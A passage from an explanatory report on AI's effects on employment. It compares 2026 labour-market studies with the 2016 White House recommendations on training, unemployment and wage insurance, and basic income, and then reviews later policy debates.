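They found no sign of mass job loss either. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The Stanford and Yale results can both be right because the group that lost jobs is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them started out in the two most exposed fifths. An 11 percent fall in that group comes to about 0.6 percent of all jobs, which a study of occupations nationwide could easily miss.

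### Where the evidence conflicted in late 2026

The Yale group repeated its analysis on October 14 and again found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) took a position between Yale's and Stanford's in the staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, calling the effects on the labor market "small and somewhat mixed." They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come.

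Researchers disagree more sharply about recent graduates. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates with the most exposed degrees. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found no unusual rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase.

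These findings conflict partly because the studies count different things. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, but earns less and does not appear in payroll records as a programmer. The Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings it finds to such moves into lower-paying sectors. It also singles out the most exposed degrees, while Fairlie and Wu's main results cover all recent graduates. The choice of data matters too, because the Stanford gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, with most of the difference in education, health care and public administration.

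Stanford researchers found that employers had adjusted by hiring less, not by changing base salaries. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the asset manager Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment but 6.7 percent lower real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most. The wage effect was largest among the lowest paid and absent among top earners, whereas the British fall in job postings was in well-paid work. Low-paid Americans had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may have been a return to normal.

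Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on November 23 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who made the estimate, agree with Stanford researchers that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." The 1.5 million figure depends on extending the growth of 2005 to 2019 in a straight line, and the researchers who made the estimate caution that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

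The effect also differs between men and women. The Stanford economists found that women were more exposed on average. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Smith (2026) traced most of the difference in growth to workers without a bachelor's degree.

The evidence suggests that AI probably has not had a large effect on total employment through mid-2026. Hiring for exposed entry-level jobs has probably declined, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause of part of that decline.

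### What happened to the drivers

Heavy truck drivers made up more than half of the 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs that the CEA considered under threat in 2016. Their number grew by about a fifth, from 1.68 million in May 2015 to just over 2 million in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Driverless trucks were barely in use by then. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Robotaxis were further along. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week that spring, but only in a handful of cities.

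The CEA's gross estimate could still prove right, since the CEA allowed that the change might take years or decades. But such a count is little help in predicting the following ten years. Trucking employment rose while the technology was still being tested, and the first measurable decline was among junior programmers and other young office workers, whose jobs had looked much safer.

### What official statistics cannot yet show

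American statistics cannot link a firm's use of AI to what then happens to its workers. Equitable Growth, a think tank, points out that federal surveys often ask firms only yes-or-no questions about AI and do not connect the answers to employment records. The monthly household survey is also too small to track a group such as 23-year-old programmers precisely. Much of the debate therefore relies on payroll data from one private company, ADP, which now works with Stanford to update the main results every month.

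In July 2025 the Trump administration called for an AI Workforce Research Hub within the US Labor Department, to publish regular analyses and plan for different scenarios. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) provides an official classification of exposure, but it cannot show who has adopted AI. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that predictions of AI-driven unemployment have not come true. The institute still wants large firms and government agencies to report how AI affects their employment and wages. Such reports would provide the missing evidence on how adoption affects jobs, if firms could separate the effect of AI from that of everything else they were doing.

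In Britain, the AI and Future of Work Unit plans to track what AI can do, which firms use it, how jobs and vacancies change, who gains and loses, and how wages and the tax base respond. Publication requires agreement across government. The government is also building an AI Economics Institute, and at the Budget it announced another £23 million for the work. The unit intends to count new occupations as they emerge. A fair test of the four kinds of work that the White House predicted in 2016 would need those figures.

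## What the reports tell governments to do

In December 2016 the White House made its recommendations without waiting for such figures. It thought that the effects of AI might be impossible to separate from those of trade, weak competition and past policy, and that people who lost their jobs would need help whatever the cause. Most of its proposals would therefore apply to workers whether or not AI had affected their jobs.

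### The three strategies of 2016

The first strategy was to invest in AI. The White House wanted more federal money for research and a larger, more diverse AI workforce, and it saw cyberdefense and fraud detection as promising uses. It also worried that hiring software that learns from a company's current staff might favor applicants who resemble them, and suggested that job seekers might need new legal protections. A large company with most of a market's customer data could use AI to improve its product faster than any newcomer, but the White House thought it was probably too early to judge what this meant for competition policy.

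The second strategy, education and training, began with preschool, where the United States ranked 28th of 38 countries for the share of four-year-olds enrolled. The White House also wanted computer science classes for all schoolchildren, two free years of community college, twice as many registered apprenticeships and much more money for retraining adults.

The third strategy was to aid workers. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance. The White House wanted every state to offer 26 weeks of benefits, with up to 52 more in states with high unemployment or rapid job losses. It also proposed wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. Workers who lost a job after more than 20 years typically earned nearly a quarter less in the next one. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would receive up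 to half the difference, or $5,000 a year. The payment would also give people a reason to accept such a job quickly instead of giving up on work.

The White House also called for a higher minimum wage, overtime pay for 4.2 million more people and stronger protections for union organizing. It expected AI to shift income from wages to profits, and the United States taxed investment income more lightly than wages. President Obama had therefore proposed a top rate of 28 percent on capital gains and dividends, a higher estate tax, and an end to the rule that cancels the tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies.

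### Testing the training sum

The White House's most specific claim about training rests on a footnote. The largest federal training program had a budget of about $3 billion and trained about 175,000 people a year. The White House considered raising the budget to $18 billion and assumed that all the new money would pay for training at $6,000 a person:

($18 billion − $3 billion) ÷ $6,000 = 2.5 million more people a year

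The 2016 White House report said that an extra $15 billion a year would match Germany's spending as a share of the economy. In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on active labor market policy, which covers training, job-search help and other programs that get people into work. Other OECD countries spent 0.6 percent on average. American GDP was nearly $19 trillion, so the extra $15 billion would have raised the American figure only from about 0.1 to about 0.2 percent. The White House seems to have applied the sixfold gap in total spending to a single program. Reaching the OECD average would have cost roughly $90 billion more a year.

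The White House's figure of $6,000 a person also looks too low. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic combined 56 randomized American studies in Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* and found an average cost of about $13,000 a person. Inflation since 2016 explains perhaps $2,000 of the difference. At that cost, the extra $15 billion would train about 1.15 million people a year, less than half the number the White House expected.

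Roodman and Massenkoff found that an offer of a training place raised a person's chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year. With 1.15 million places, that means 23,000 to 35,000 more people in work than there would be without the training. For comparison, the CEA estimated in 2016 that self-driving vehicles threatened at least 2.2 million jobs. Training would therefore do little about mass unemployment, but it may still be worth paying for. The government recovers more than half the cost through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programs roughly break even overall.

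Most of the people in these studies were young or poor. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and employment, reports that they typically trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide or welder. A displaced accountant might need years of retraining to earn as much as before.

Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) describes more direct evidence. Karen Ni of Harvard and other researchers followed the earnings of displaced workers in the same federal program the White House wanted to expand. Training raised earnings for every group, but the gain was 25 percent smaller for workers from occupations highly exposed to AI. Among workers from exposed jobs, those who trained for another exposed job gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. The workers had lost their jobs for many reasons, not just AI, and had earned about $40,000 a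 year on average. They also chose to train, so the results are less reliable than those of a randomized trial.

A few programs do much better. Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas screen applicants closely, ask employers what to teach and place people directly into jobs in a growing industry. According to Work Shift, some programs of this kind have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because good relationships with employers take years to build. That makes the programs hard to expand once a wave of layoffs has begun, so Anthropic recommends testing and enlarging the best ones now.

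### The dispute over basic income

If retraining doesn't lead to work for everyone, governments could pay a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to every person with no conditions attached. The White House argued against using one to replace existing programs such as food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Its argument came from a speech Furman gave in July 2016. He thought adopting a basic income would mean giving up on keeping people in work. He did not expect automation to make most people unemployable, but he worried that workers would lack the skills for the new jobs or fail to find them. He thought training and job-search help would address that more directly than cash.

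In the same speech, Furman also objected that replacing targeted programs with a universal payment would leave less for the poor. Poor families lose if the government divides the money they now receive among everyone, unless it also raises a great deal of new revenue. Paying 250 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3 trillion a year, compared with total federal spending of about $3.9 trillion in 2016.

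Supporters of a basic income disagree about whether it should replace existing programs. The conservative writer Charles Murray wanted a cash grant instead of the welfare state, while many on the left would keep most programs and add cash. Furman's point about the poor applies mainly to Murray's version. Supporters also deny that they are giving up on work. They argue that poor people, who often lose benefits when they take a job, would keep a basic income and could live on it while they retrained or looked for a better job. The former union leader Andy Stern went further and argued that technology might leave too few good jobs for training to help.

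In a trial that the research group OpenResearch reported in 2024, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. They were about two percentage points less likely to be employed than a comparison group, and worked a little over an hour less a week. The drop is real, but far from a mass withdrawal from work. The trial can't settle the larger dispute over whether enough jobs will exist. Furman's case depends on there being jobs to train people for, and the White House's own box on the end of work had described a future in which there might not be.

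### One sentence for the worst case

The White House wrote that if AI displaced far more people than earlier technologies had, the government would probably need "a more aggressive policy response." This might include job creation, new support for training, a stronger safety net and further measures against inequality. The White House did not specify what level of unemployment would trigger this response, how much it would cost or which agency would lead it. It also wrote that unemployment insurance might need a major upgrade if losses approached Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 percent of jobs.

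Even a much better unemployment system might not be enough. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that Congress did not design the system for large structural changes in the economy. The system supports people while they look for another job, which helps less when their whole occupation is shrinking. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) goes further than the 2016 plan by separating steps that make sense in any scenario from responses that governments should prepare and hold in reserve.

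### Old proposals under a new title

The dates mostly support the criticism that the White House repackaged proposals it already had. The administration set its apprenticeship goal in 2014, proposed free community college in January 2015, and proposed wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits in January 2016, all before it announced its AI initiative in May 2016. Evermore's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* traces the current plan for reforming unemployment insurance back further, to bipartisan commissions of 1980 and 1996. The parts of the 2016 report that were specifically about AI, such as research funding and protections against biased hiring software, would do little for a displaced truck driver.

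The White House acknowledged that most of its proposals would matter even without AI. That is an advantage when nobody knows which jobs AI will affect. A subsidy for truck drivers in 2016 would have gone to an occupation that then grew by about a fifth. Unemployment insurance helps anyone eligible who loses a job, without requiring proof that AI was the cause. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser whose 2026 paper is described in Work Shift, makes a similar case for acting early. She writes that if the shock turns out to be small, "we have spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway."

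But general programs reflect assumptions about who will need them. The White House expected the losses to fall mainly on low-paid workers who already had jobs. By 2026, the clearest decline was in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who never gets a first job usually lacks the earnings record needed to claim unemployment insurance, and has no lost wages for wage insurance to replace. Well-paid workers would also have gained little. The January 2016 proposal for wage insurance capped payments at $10,000 over two years and excluded anyone earning $50,000 or more in the new job, so a programmer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing.

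### What happened after January 2017

The Obama administration had a month left, and Congress never enacted most of the program.

| Proposal in 2016 | Where it stood in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sixfold increase in training money | Not enacted |
| Two free years of community college | Not enacted nationally, though some states offer it |
| 26 weeks of unemployment insurance in every state | Most states offer up to 26 weeks, but some offer less |
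| Wage insurance for displaced workers | No general program |
| Higher minimum wage | Federal rate still $7.25 an hour, with higher rates in many states |
| Overtime pay for 4.2 million more people | A federal judge struck down the rule in 2017 |
| Higher taxes on capital | Not enacted; a 2017 law cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and doubled the estate tax exemption |

Investment in AI did grow enormously, but with private money. The CEA counts $109 billion of private American investment in 2024 alone.

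Congress quickly expanded unemployment insurance during the pandemic in 2020, adding weekly payments, extra weeks of benefits and a separate program for the self-employed, then let them all expire in 2021. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from a group that campaigns for workers' rights, calls this a patchwork and argues for rebuilding the system before the next crisis. Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet and Representative Don Beyer have introduced a bill with most of the reforms NELP wants, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. Casselman (2026), in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*, reports that labor experts doubt the present system would cover many of the workers most at risk from AI.

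The White House had also suggested extending Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, to workers displaced by automation. Congress instead let the program lapse, and it has accepted no new groups of workers since July 2022. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program never reached many of the people it was meant for, and that any successor must be fast and large enough to match the losses. Workers also had to show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. Showing the same for AI would be difficult, because even economists with millions of payroll records still can't say how many jobs AI has eliminated.

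### What later governments chose

In their 2022 study, the White House and the European Commission recommended that governments pay for training and help with changing jobs, encourage kinds of AI that benefit workers, and give regulators the means to check that AI systems treat workers fairly. The last two recommendations, which went beyond the 2016 program, respond to the study's finding that AI can change a job without eliminating it, as when an app directs a taxi driver.

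In January 2026, by contrast, the Council of Economic Advisers called for faster permits for data centers, fewer federal and state regulations, more energy production and more exports of American AI. It also praised the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it instead of over several years. The policy chapter of its report contains no training or income support for displaced workers. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included some retraining, but the council left that out of its summary of the plan.

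This program is supposed to benefit workers through economic growth. The council predicts that the 2025 act will raise real wages by $4,000 to $7,200 per worker, and that deregulation will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. Both are the administration's forecasts for its own policies. Under Obama, the council pointed out in 2016 that for much of the period since the late 1970s, productivity grew without raising real wages for low-paid and even middle-income workers. The 2025 act also cut spending on Medicaid and food assistance, both of which the Obama White House had wanted to strengthen for people who lost their jobs.

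In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2024), a think tank, Furman questioned the related view that flexible labor markets would let workers adjust to AI without much government help. He noted that the United States already had the least regulated labor market and some of the least generous unemployment benefits in the OECD, yet ranked near the bottom for the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work.

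The British government has put training first. It aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, mostly through short courses in using AI at work. These courses may help people keep up in their present jobs, but they don't retrain anyone for a new occupation, so the American evidence on six-month programs is of little use in judging them. Britain also has a Jobs Guarantee, which offers a six-month subsidized job to young people who have claimed benefits and looked for work for 18 months. This is closer to what the Obama White House mentioned only for the worst case. It reaches some people whom unemployment insurance misses, though only after a long wait.

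### Where economists disagreed in 2026

By 2026 there were many more proposals. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts them into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts," and argues that they solve different problems over different periods. Many of the buffers resemble ideas that were already familiar in 2016. For example, the *AI Disruption Plan* from the think tank Third Way again proposes federal wage insurance, this time for workers above a certain age.

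Economists disagree about how narrowly governments should target help. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted, adjustable policies, on the grounds that AI will affect some workers far more than others. Lipson wants a strategy specifically for people starting their careers, possibly including subsidized apprenticeships. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that governments could help young workers and then discover that older ones needed it more. Special subsidies for radiologists, for example, would have been wasted. The magazine prefers policies that work for any economic shock. The Stanford evidence supports paying attention to young workers, but it isn't firm enough to justify designing the whole safety net around them.

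The reports also disagree about whether governments should try to shape the technology itself. The White House noted in 2016 that companies develop the kinds of technology that are most profitable, so incentives can influence whether machines replace workers or assist them. But its first strategy simply called for more AI. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, writing for the Hamilton Project (2026), want governments to steer AI toward tools that make human skills more valuable. Such tools are hard to identify in advance, because the same program can help one accountant and let a firm dismiss another.

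The Economic Policy Institute (2026) argues that the focus on AI distracts from employers' excessive power over workers. It recommends better social insurance, low unemployment and fewer obstacles to forming unions. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes combining these aims by having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also bring unions into contact with new members.

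The reports disagree on who should pay. Third Way wants the money to come from technology owners and investors. The proposals Brookings reviews include public funds that would own shares in AI companies and a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure AI use. A token tax would bring in money as soon as firms used AI, but it would tax firms that use AI to replace their staff the same as firms that use it to help them. A public fund would avoid that problem, but it would pay out little unless AI companies became very profitable, and people might lose their jobs well before then.
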